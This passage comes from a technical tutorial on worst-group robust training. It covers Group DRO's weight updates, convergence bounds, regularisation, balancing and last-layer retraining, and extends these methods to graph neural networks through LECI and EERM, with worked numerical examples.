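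Invariance methods also differ in which shifts they can handle. If only the distribution of inputs changes, any set of features that includes all the inputs already meets IRM's condition, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. V-REx can still help by directing a limited model towards inputs that it handles badly. Krueger and colleagues changed the proportions of digits or shades between the coloured environments and tried 340 random settings for each method. Under strong imbalance, IRM never did better than chance, and V-REx did so in only 2 to 24 per cent of the trials, depending on the kind of imbalance. In simulated linear data where the noise varied, V-REx did poorly and was worse than IRM.

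Someone who already suspects that colour is the shortcut can avoid the dispute by defining environments by colour and label together. The case for invariance methods is strongest when the shortcut is unknown and its relationship to the label varies across many environments. Regret is the safer choice when there are three or four environments with different noise levels and no candidate for a stable mechanism, as long as each environment has enough data to fit a reference model.

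## How to train on the worst environment

After choosing the environments and the quantity to compare, one has to minimise the maximum of that quantity over the environments. Only the worst environment determines this maximum, and which one is worst can change from one training step to the next. Group DRO therefore keeps a weight for each environment and gradually shifts weight towards those with high loss. The method is simple and adds little computing time. With neural networks, however, it usually helps only if something stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly, and simpler ways of balancing the data perform almost as well on most benchmarks.

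### The algorithm step by step

By the mixture theorem, the highest risk over $m$ environments equals the highest weighted average of their risks. Training can therefore solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and the weights $q_e$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The algorithm alternates between the two halves of this problem. It raises the weights of environments with high loss, then changes the parameters to lower the weighted loss. Konti and colleagues give a version that updates all the weights at every step. With ordinary losses in place of their robust ones, it runs as follows:

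1. Choose initial parameters and a weight for each environment, for example $1/m$.
2. Compute the model's average loss $L_e$ in each environment and the gradient $\nabla L_e$, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to increase that loss fastest.
3. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_e)$. The step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights react.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
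5. Move the parameters against the weighted gradient: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_e q_e\nabla L_e$.
6. Return to step 2.

Suppose there are three environments with equal weights and losses of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, and the step size $\eta_q$ is 0.5.

| Loss | Old weight | Factor $\exp(0.5\times\text{loss})$ | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.333 | 1.350 | 0.450 | 0.29 |
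| 0.8 | 0.333 | 1.492 | 0.497 | 0.32 |
| 1.2 | 0.333 | 1.822 | 0.607 | 0.39 |

The products sum to 1.555, and dividing each by this sum gives the new weights. The parameters then move against $0.29\,\nabla L_1+0.32\,\nabla L_2+0.39\,\nabla L_3$, so all three environments still influence the model.

If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The factors multiply across steps, so each weight depends on the sum of all past losses in its environment. An environment that has the highest loss for many steps therefore gains a lot of weight, while a single batch with an unusually high loss changes the weights only a little.

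With a step size of zero, the weights never change, so the algorithm is ERM with equal weight on each environment. With a very large step size, nearly all the weight goes to the worst environment. Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm worked much like this, picking out the groups with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and updated the weights gradually instead.

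Their own version draws an environment at random, takes an example from it, updates only that environment's weight and then renormalises all the weights. It then moves the parameters against the example's gradient, multiplied by the environment's new weight. In practice they use small batches instead of single examples. Training takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time in both cases.

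To minimise the highest regret instead, the algorithm uses $L_e-b_e$ in step 3, where $b_e$ is the baseline for environment $e$. Step 5 stays the same.

### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound on the error $\varepsilon_T$ after $T$ steps, which is the difference between the model's highest risk and the lowest one achievable:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}.$$

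The constants $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, gradients and losses. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many steps. With four environments and all three constants equal to 1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 153,000 steps.

The proof requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which means that the loss at the average of two parameter settings is never higher than the average of their losses. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, but neural networks don't. The bound is also for the average of the parameters over all steps, whereas people who train networks normally keep the parameters from a single step.

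Sagawa and colleagues choose an environment at random at each step, which makes the bound looser than necessary. Each environment comes up only once in $m$ steps on average, so an unbiased estimate of its loss must be zero at most steps and $m$ times the observed loss at the others. These estimates vary a lot, so the number of examples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows like $m^2(\log m)/\epsilon^2$.

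Later algorithms need fewer examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, draw one example from every environment at each step, which reduces the total to the order of $m(\log m)/\epsilon^2$. With $m = 20$ environments, this is a reduction by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants. No algorithm can do better than the order of $m/\epsilon^2$, so further improvement is limited to a factor of about $\log m$, again ignoring constants.

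Zhang and colleagues reach the same total with one example per step by treating the choice of environment as a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns about a slot machine only by playing it. The gambler has to divide the plays between machines that look promising and machines whose payoffs are still uncertain. They also describe a third method that reaches this total by limiting the size of unusually large gradients.

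Training also needs to be adjusted when environments differ in size. Zhang and colleagues present one algorithm that samples large environments more often and another that draws larger batches from them. The second is better for small environments. If the largest environment has 10,000 examples and the smallest has 100, the error bound for the smallest is about 1 with more frequent sampling and 0.11 with larger batches, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the largest environment, the bound is 0.01 with more frequent sampling and 0.02 with larger batches.

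All these rates assume convexity and fresh examples at every step. A neural network is instead trained on the same examples many times and can memorise them.

### A network that fits every training example

When a network fits all the training data, its training loss is close to zero in every environment. Changing the environments' weights therefore barely changes the average loss, and the ERM solution already minimises the highest training loss.

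Sagawa and colleagues observed this when they trained with standard settings until the networks fitted the data. They used two networks pretrained on other data: the image network ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT for MultiNLI. Group DRO and ERM both reached at least 99 per cent training accuracy in the worst group of each dataset. On CelebA, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1 per cent with both methods, and on MultiNLI it was 66.4 per cent with Group DRO and 65.7 per cent with ERM.

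Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO reached 76.9 per cent accuracy in the worst group and ERM reached 60.0 per cent, although both fitted every training image. This is possibly because a classifier's training loss is usually very small but not zero, so the group weights can still influence which of many perfect fits training reaches.

A simulation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) shows how a network can fit a minority without learning anything useful about it. The data had one feature with a stable relation to the label, one shortcut that was easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the shortcut to classify the majority and the noise to memorise the minority. The model was right on the training data but failed on new minority examples, because their noise was different.

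### Regularisation and early stopping

Regularisation is any restriction that makes it harder for a model to fit the training data exactly. Sagawa and colleagues tested two kinds. The first adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, which keeps the parameters small. They raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second is early stopping. They trained the image networks for only one pass over the data and the language model for three.

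| Setting | Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

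These are test accuracies. A restricted network can't fit every example, so the objective now determines which ones it fits poorly. ERM fits small groups poorly because they contribute little to the average loss. After one pass over Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was only 7.1 per cent even on the training data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 74.2 per cent on the training data and higher on the test data.

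The early-stopping results overstate Group DRO's advantage, since nobody who cared about the worst group would choose a setting in which ERM gets 6.7 per cent in that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned the penalty and training length separately for each method, and selected the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds, 47.8 on CelebA and 66.4 on MultiNLI. Group DRO reached 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7, a lead of 28, 41 and 11 points. Its average accuracy was 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points lower than ERM's.

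Stronger penalties didn't help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. Tuning on Waterbirds was also easier than usual, because the researchers had placed half the validation birds of each type on each background. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with validation data as unbalanced as the training data.

In another experiment, they gave Group DRO imperfect groups on CelebA. They replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Crossing these attributes with hair colour produced 64 groups. With the strong penalty in every case, accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 when Group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8 for ERM. Group DRO kept most of its advantage over ERM, although wearing lipstick was still closely related to gender, the shortcut.

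### Adjusting for the size of the environment

Even a strongly regularised model tends to overfit small environments more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, while the gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. Two groups with equal training loss can therefore have very different true risks.

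Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. Ghosal and Li later used the same term in PG-DRO. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. With $C=2$, the term is 0.27 for the smallest group in Waterbirds, which has 56 images, and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498. The smallest group therefore counts as worse than the largest until its training loss is about 0.23 lower.

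The added term doesn't depend on the parameters, so it affects training only through the weights. In ERM it would add a constant to the average and have no effect on training.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised accuracy in the worst group from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, cutting the error there by more than a third, but average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent. A value of $C=2$ worked best on the Waterbirds validation data. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong, improving results for the small groups but worsening them for the large ones.

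### Fixed weights instead of changing ones

A simpler approach is to choose the weights before training and keep them fixed. Usually each group gets a weight inversely proportional to its size, so that all groups have equal influence. Whether fixed weights can replace Group DRO depends on the shape of the loss.

If the loss is convex, Sagawa and colleagues prove under mild conditions that training with some fixed set of weights gives the min-max solution, but finding those weights requires solving the min-max problem first. In the two-mean example, training with a weight $q_B$ on environment B predicts $10q_B$. When the noise is equal in both environments, min-max training predicts 5, so equal weights are correct. If the noise variance is 1 in A and 36 in B, min-max training on raw risk predicts 6.75, which corresponds to a weight of 0.675 on B. Equal weights would still predict 5, and the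 highest risk would be 61 instead of 46.6.

For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample works like a choice between three models with the following losses.

| Model | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The third model has the lowest maximum loss. But if the weight on environment 1 is $w$, the three models' weighted losses are $1-w$, $w$ and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so the third model never minimizes the weighted loss. This can't happen with a convex loss, because averaging the parameters of the first two models would give a model with a loss of at most 0.5 in both environments.

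The measured difference between Group DRO and fixed weighting varied across datasets. In the table, fixed weighting means sampling from each group equally often. Each method had the same choice of penalties and training lengths, but only Group DRO could also use the size adjustment.

| Dataset | ERM | Fixed weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 1.1 |
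| CelebA | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 88.9% ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% ± 1.6 | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 77.7% ± 1.4 |

Fixed weighting achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, where Group DRO was 3.4 and 5.6 points better than fixed weighting. On MultiNLI, fixed weighting was slightly worse than ERM, probably because some groups are easier to fit than others of the same size, and equal weights don't adjust for this.

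### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues argue that simple balancing is competitive with Group DRO when every method is tuned thoroughly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, ran each combination five times, and selected among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, to the three datasets above. The model has to recognise toxic comments, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

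They balanced the data in two ways. Reweighting draws examples from small classes or groups more often. Subsampling discards examples before training until every group is the same size as the smallest. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting of classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
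| Reweighting of groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling of groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets its mean is 81.3 per cent, the same as for reweighted groups and lower than the 82.2 per cent for subsampling. MultiNLI is also the only dataset on which the methods that use group labels in training show a statistically significant difference.

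ERM did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, scoring 85.5 per cent instead of 63.7 on Waterbirds and 79.7 instead of 47.8 on CelebA. Most of this difference probably comes from the wider search, which also covered learning rates and batch sizes. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7.2 on CelebA, but stays at about 10 on MultiNLI. Much of the advantage that Sagawa and colleagues reported on the image datasets therefore depended on how well they had tuned ERM.

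The search relied on group labels in the validation data, even for methods that don't use them in training. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampled groups. A team that can label only a few thousand examples should therefore label validation data first.

Their explanation for MultiNLI is that the shortcut there is mild. Only about 7 per cent of its training examples contain one of the negation words, so a classifier still has to learn other features to do well. Balancing the groups completely removes the link between negation and label, but it leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 examples. Group DRO can instead put just enough weight on the groups where the shortcut fails.

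On Waterbirds, subsampling keeps only 224 of 4,795 images and still reaches 89.1 per cent. The network had already learned general visual features from millions of other photographs, so it may need few examples to tell two types of bird apart. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether benchmarks solvable with so little data represent real problems.

### Why discarding data can beat reweighting it

Reweighting and subsampling give groups the same influence on the average loss, but they can produce different models. Suppose a straight line can separate two classes perfectly. Logistic regression without regularisation then moves towards the line that is as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Giving an example ten times as much weight doesn't change that line, but subsampling can change it by removing the nearest examples.

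A larger group also tends to contain examples farther from its mean. If each group's values are normally distributed, the most extreme of 3,498 examples in one direction is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 56 is about 2.3. A boundary halfway between the two groups' nearest examples is then too close to the centre of the small group. Reducing both groups to 56 examples removes this bias. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a library for testing and improving robustness to changes in data sources. It cites theoretical work on the role of such extreme examples, and a 2020 finding that subsampling the majority worked in networks large enough to memorise their data, while giving more weight to the minority failed.

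Idrissi and colleagues' results for deep networks fit this account. With weak regularisation and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and 10.3 with Group DRO, but only 1.5 with subsampling. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with Group DRO. They recommend trying subsampling first, which is sensible if the smallest group has enough examples. If the smallest group has only ten, subsampling would leave ten in every other group.

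### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which takes even less computation. DFR first trains the whole network with ERM, then freezes everything except the last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. It then trains a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

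DFR is based on the idea that ERM already learns the useful features but gives too much weight to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the network would recognise both the bird and the background, and only how the last layer combines them would need correcting. DFR requires group labels only for the held-out examples, whereas Group DRO requires them for all the training data.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the approach works. Earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ERM makes features within each class nearly identical on the training data but not on new data, so held-out examples contain more information. They did not find this on four benchmarks within the usual training time.

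Retraining the last layer gave a large improvement over ERM when the held-out data had better balanced groups than the training data, but none when the group proportions were the same. When both methods used equally balanced data of the same size, their worst-group accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Retraining the last layer is therefore mainly a low-compute way to balance the data.

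The same applies to some variants that don't use group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $\beta_y\exp(-\gamma\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the ERM model's probability for the correct label and $\beta_y$ corrects for class size. If $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ gets about 25 times as much weight as one of the same class with $\hat p=0.9$. Most examples that an ERM model gets badly wrong come from groups where the shortcut fails, so these weights partly balance the groups.

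Whether retraining the last layer is enough depends on the features ERM has learned. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. If ERM has hardly learned the medically relevant feature, retraining the last layer can do little to make the model use it.

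A more recent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), made the task harder by leaving very few minority examples in both the training and the validation data. Methods that correct a model using explanations of its decisions generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut, so they did not test training with it from the start.

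Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation gave the most consistent improvement. This explanation-based method adds altered versions of the training images to remove the shortcut from the data. Its advantage is plausible when the minority is tiny, because reweighting can only repeat existing examples. The comparison also weakens the advice to rely on validation data, because there were too few minority examples to choose settings reliably.

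### Signs that training is failing

Most failures of Group DRO don't show up in the average training curve. Finding them requires recording the weight, training loss and held-out loss of each environment.

If one weight stays close to 1 while the loss in that environment no longer falls, the algorithm is stuck. The environment may be noisy, in which case regret is a better quantity to compare. Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average of the $k$ highest risks instead of the single highest, so that no environment can receive more than $1/k$ of the weight. With 20 hospitals and $k=4$, an outlier gets at most a quarter. This protects the worst hospital less, so it is the wrong choice if training could fix what makes that hospital hard to predict.

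An environment's weight can also stay high after its loss falls, because weights depend on past losses. In the three-environment example, suppose that the losses of 0.6 and 1.2 swap after ten steps. The new worst environment needs another ten steps to match the weight of the old one. A smaller step size doesn't shorten this delay, but it keeps the weights closer together, so the new worst environment has more influence in the meantime.

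Too large a step size $\eta_q$ can also make the weight jump back and forth between environments, so that their losses rise and fall in turn. In the noiseless two-mean example with $\eta_\theta=0.1$, the prediction settles at 5 if $\eta_q$ is 0.1. If $\eta_q$ is 0.5, almost all the weight moves to B whenever the prediction is too low and back to A whenever it is too high. The prediction then swings between about 4 and 6, and the highest risk reaches about 36 instead of 25. If the jumps come from sampling noise, estimating the losses from larger batches also helps.

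When a model overfits the smallest environment, the gap between its training and held-out accuracy on that environment grows. In the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO and of the reweighting methods peaked early and then declined during long training. Stopping at the peak requires enough validation data to locate it. A validation set of 1,000 images in the proportions of the Waterbirds training data would contain about 12 from the smallest group, so one more error would change the measured accuracy for that group by about 8 points. Pooling the results of several random splits gives a steadier estimate.

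A small drop in average accuracy is normal, but it is a warning sign if the worst environment doesn't improve on held-out data or if the measure that matters in practice gets worse. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which studies models that produce structured annotations, standard Group DRO lowered the average loss over groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted annotations that are correct with the share of correct annotations the model finds, fell by 2.11 points for main codes and 1.35 for subcodes. A falling loss is therefore not enough to show that the weights are helping. A modified reweighting scheme raised both scores by 1.13 points, and *STaR-DRO* attributes the difference to the form and stability of the weight updates.

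## How to apply the objective to graph models

The weight update requires the loss in each environment, which can be hard to compute for graphs. With many separate graphs and known environments, the computation is the same as for other data. In a single large graph, links join nodes from different environments, so the loss in one environment also depends on data from the others. If the data has no environment labels, a method has to create or infer the environments, and the guarantees then require stronger assumptions.

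### What can change in a graph

A graph model receives links as well as features, and either can change without the other. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides covariate shift on graphs into changes in structure, size and features, and concept shift into changes in how the features relate to the label and changes in how the links relate to it. Label proportions can also change. For a model that predicts which users of a social network are students, the changes could look like this:

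| What changes | Example | What to compare between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Users stop filling in their profiles. | The average of each feature |
| Structure | A new tool for suggesting friends doubles the number of friendships. | The number of links per node |
| Label proportions | More students join. | The share of each label |
| Relation between links and labels | Students befriend more people who aren't students. | The share of links that join nodes with the same label |

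How much harm a change does depends on how the GNN combines messages. If a user gains twice as many friends, and the new ones are just like the old ones, the result doubles when the GNN sums messages but stays the same when it averages them.

The shift in the last row of the table is the most dangerous for a GNN. Suppose students are coded as 1 and everyone else as −1, and 80 per cent of each user's friends have the same status as the user. The average status of a student's friends is then 0.6. If only 40 per cent have the same status, the average falls to −0.2, and a model that takes the friends' status as a sign of the user's own is wrong more often than right. This can happen even if the profiles and the share of students stay the same.

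In practice, these changes often occur together. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for distribution shift on graphs, calls a shift a concept shift even when it includes some covariate shift, because a new correlation between a feature and the label also changes the distribution of the inputs. The comparisons in the table can show which division of the data captures the expected change.

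### Many graphs with known environments

One dataset in GOOD consists of molecules, and the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits HIV replication. The loss on each molecule counts towards the loss for that molecule's environment, and the rest of Group DRO training is the same as for images.

The choice of environments deserves more thought. Three variables are common for molecules:

- **Scaffold.** The core structure suits a project that will move on to new families of compounds. Many scaffolds occur in only a few molecules, so one has to merge similar ones before estimating a risk for each.
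- **Size.** The number of atoms is easy to count, but sizes are ordered. If the training molecules have 10 to 30 atoms and the new ones have 50, the new environment lies outside the training range, like the next year in data that drift steadily.
- **Assay.** An assay is the laboratory test that produced the label. Some assays are noisier than others, so regret is usually a better quantity to compare than raw risk.

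Gui, Li and colleagues offer each dataset with two kinds of shift. For covariate shift, they sort the graphs by a variable such as scaffold and put graphs with different values in the training, validation and test sets. For concept shift, every set contains all the values, but the correlation between value and label differs between sets. In real data, they create these correlations by including each graph in a set with a probability that depends on its value and its label.

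They deliberately use training environments whose correlations are similar to one another but different from those in the test set, because mixing very different correlations would weaken the shortcut. As with the coloured digits, no mixture of the training environments then has the test correlation. If the shortcut is known, it's therefore better to group the training data by combinations of shortcut and label.

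The known environments can also help a model to decide which part of each graph to use. Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this with a method called LECI. They assume that one part of each graph, such as a functional group in a molecule, determines the label, and that the environment influences only the rest. LECI trains four networks together:

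1. A selector chooses the edges that should form the determining part.
2. A classifier predicts the label from the selected part.
3. A second network tries to predict the environment from the selected part. The selector learns to make this impossible, which removes structure that is typical of one environment.
4. A third network tries to predict the label from the remainder. The selector learns to prevent this too, so that nothing relevant stays behind.

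If the environment influences the remainder but the label doesn't, the two conditions together identify the determining part exactly. If the remainder is also related to the label, condition 4 is too strict, and LECI gives priority to condition 3. Features and structure can change separately, and selecting edges can't remove a shortcut that exists only in the node features, such as a colour. LECI therefore first filters information about the environment out of the features.

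As with other kinds of data, min-max training gives corrupted graphs more weight because their losses are high. *Robust OOD Graph Learning via Mean Constraints and Noise Reduction* (Zhou, 2025) lowers the weight of a graph if few graphs of the same class resemble it. But correct examples of rare types also have few similar graphs, so this rule can lower the weight of cases that min-max training should protect. It is safer to inspect a sample of the high-loss graphs before lowering any weights.

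### One graph with known node environments

In a citation network, a social network or a collection of web pages, the examples are nodes of one graph. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition of risk to this case by dividing the graph into overlapping subgraphs, one for each node. The subgraph for node $v$, called its ego-graph $G_v$, contains all nodes within $L$ steps of $v$, where $L$ is the number of layers in the GNN. The GNN uses only information in $G_v$ to predict the label $y_v$, so the pair $(G_v,y_v)$ can serve as an example.

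A mask then picks out the nodes of each environment. Let $m_e(v)$ be 1 if $v$ is a labelled training node in environment $e$, and 0 otherwise. The estimated risk is

$$\hat R_e(f)=\frac{\sum_v m_e(v)\,\ell(f(G_v),y_v)}{\sum_v m_e(v)}.$$

A training step has four parts:

1. Decide which links each node may use.
2. Run the GNN over the graph and compute the loss of every labelled training node.
3. Average the losses under each mask.
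4. Update the environment weights and move the parameters against the weighted gradient.

Nodes outside every mask, such as unlabelled ones, still send messages that other nodes' predictions use, because the masks only restrict which predictions count toward the loss.

### A six-node example

As an example, six papers form a network whose links make a chain, 1–2–3–4–5–6. Papers 1 to 3 are from 2018 and have the feature value 2, while papers 4 to 6 are from 2022 and have the feature value 8. The only link between the two years is paper 4's citation of paper 3. The labels, in order, are 2, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The model has one layer and predicts each paper's label as the mean of its own feature and its neighbours' features.

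Paper 3 has papers 2 and 4 as neighbours, so its prediction is $(2+2+8)/3=4$. The prediction for paper 4 is $(2+8+8)/3=6$, and both are correct. The only error is at paper 6, where the model predicts 8 instead of 9. The squared-error risk is therefore 0 in 2018 and 0.33 in 2022.

These two risks depend on each other. If the feature of paper 4 changes from 8 to 14, the prediction for paper 3 rises to 6 and the 2018 risk rises from 0 to 1.33, even though no 2018 paper has changed. With two layers, the prediction for paper 2 would also depend on paper 4, and with three layers the prediction for every 2018 paper would.

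The low risk in 2018 is also misleading, because paper 4 didn't exist yet. A model that had to classify paper 3 when it came out would have predicted 2 and missed the label by 2. Which environment counts as the worst therefore depends on whether the model can use the link to paper 4.

| Treatment of the link between papers 3 and 4 | Risk in 2018 | Risk in 2022 | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
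| Messages pass in both directions | 0 | 0.33 | 2022 |
| Messages pass only from paper 3 to paper 4 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2018 |
| No messages pass | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2022 |

With the same model and data, equal starting weights, and a step size of 0.5, the first treatment lowers the weight on 2018 to 0.46, and the second raises it to 0.62.

### Links between environments

A sensible rule is to give each node in training the links it would have when the model makes a real prediction. Which links those are depends on the environments.

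**Papers by year.** A new paper cites older ones, but nobody has cited it yet. Messages should therefore pass only from the cited paper to the citing one, as in the second row of the table. Alternatively, you can build a snapshot for each year that contains only the papers published by then, and compute that year's loss on it. Older papers can then receive messages from everything published up to that year, which is also realistic, but the GNN has to run once for each year.

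**Users by language.** Friendships between people who speak different languages will still exist after deployment, so they should stay in the graph. But if the company plans to launch in a new country, the first users there will have few links to existing users. Training should then remove some or all of the links between language groups, so the model also learns to predict without them.

In a graph of web pages grouped by university, the pages of a new university mostly link to one another. Treating each university as a separate graph reflects this and removes the dependence between environments. Some datasets already have this form. For example, *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses Twitch, a network of the streaming service's users, whose regional subgraphs have no links between them.

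Links to test nodes need the same care. Many benchmarks leave the test nodes in the graph during training and hide only their labels, so their features can still influence the model. In their experiment on arXiv papers, Wu, Yan and colleagues remove these nodes from the training graph, which they consider closer to practical use. They train on papers from before 2011 and test on papers from 2014 to 2020.

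### What dependence does to the estimates and the guarantee

If 100 papers cite the same review, its features affect all 100 predictions, and an error in those features can raise all 100 losses. A hundred nodes therefore give a less precise estimate of the risk than a hundred separate molecules, and a standard error calculated as if the nodes were independent is too small. The check for a stable worst environment, which compares two random halves of the data, also overstates stability if neighbours end up in different halves. It's better to divide the graph into regions with few links between them than to split it at random.

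The mixture theorem still holds when nodes are linked, because the expected loss in a mixture is a weighted average whether or not the examples are independent. But it assumes that the distribution of ego-graphs within each environment stays fixed, and in a connected graph, changing the proportions of the environments tends to change that distribution. Suppose Spanish speakers grow from 10 to 50 per cent of a social network. English speakers will then have more Spanish-speaking friends, so their ego-graphs will differ from those in training. A change in proportions can therefore produce an environment that is not a mixture of the old ones, whereas the theorem fully covers such a change when the examples are separate graphs.

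### One graph without environments: the EERM algorithm

Often there is only one graph and no record of environments. For this case, Wu, Yan and colleagues introduced Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), which creates virtual environments by editing the graph. Several graph editors add and delete links so that the GNN's risk differs as much as possible between the edited versions. The GNN learns to keep its risk low on average and equal across these versions.

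They motivate the method with a small linear model. Each node has a stable feature, and the label is the average of this feature over the node's neighbourhood plus noise. A second feature is the average of the neighbours' labels plus noise and a disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$ between environments. In a citation network, the stable feature might be where a paper appeared, and the second its citation index. ERM gives the two features the weights

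$$\frac{1+\sigma^2}{2+\sigma^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}.$$

The second feature gets a weight of 0.1 if $\sigma^2=8$ and 0.33 if $\sigma^2=1$. ERM therefore relies most on the unreliable feature when that feature has varied little so far, so the user has no warning that it is unreliable. Setting its weight to zero removes the disturbance from the risk, which is why EERM penalises differences between risks.

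With $K$ editors, let $G^k$ be the graph that editor $k$ produces and $R_k(\theta)$ the average loss on it. The GNN minimises

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_k(\theta)\}_{k=1}^K\big)+\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K R_k(\theta),$$

while the editors maximise the variance. This is the V-REx objective on virtual environments, except that $\beta$ now multiplies the average risk, so a small $\beta$ means a strong penalty. Training runs as follows:

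1. Each editor keeps a score for every pair of nodes and converts the scores into probabilities.
2. For each node, the editor draws a fixed number of pairs. It adds a link where there was none and deletes it where there was one.
3. The GNN makes predictions on all $K$ edited graphs. Training compares them with the original labels and computes the variance of the $K$ risks.
4. Each editor raises the probability of edits that led to a high variance. Since a link is either present or absent, ordinary gradients don't exist here, so EERM uses REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the sampled edits and their reward.
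5. After several rounds of steps 1 to 4, the GNN takes one step to lower its own objective. The cycle then starts again.

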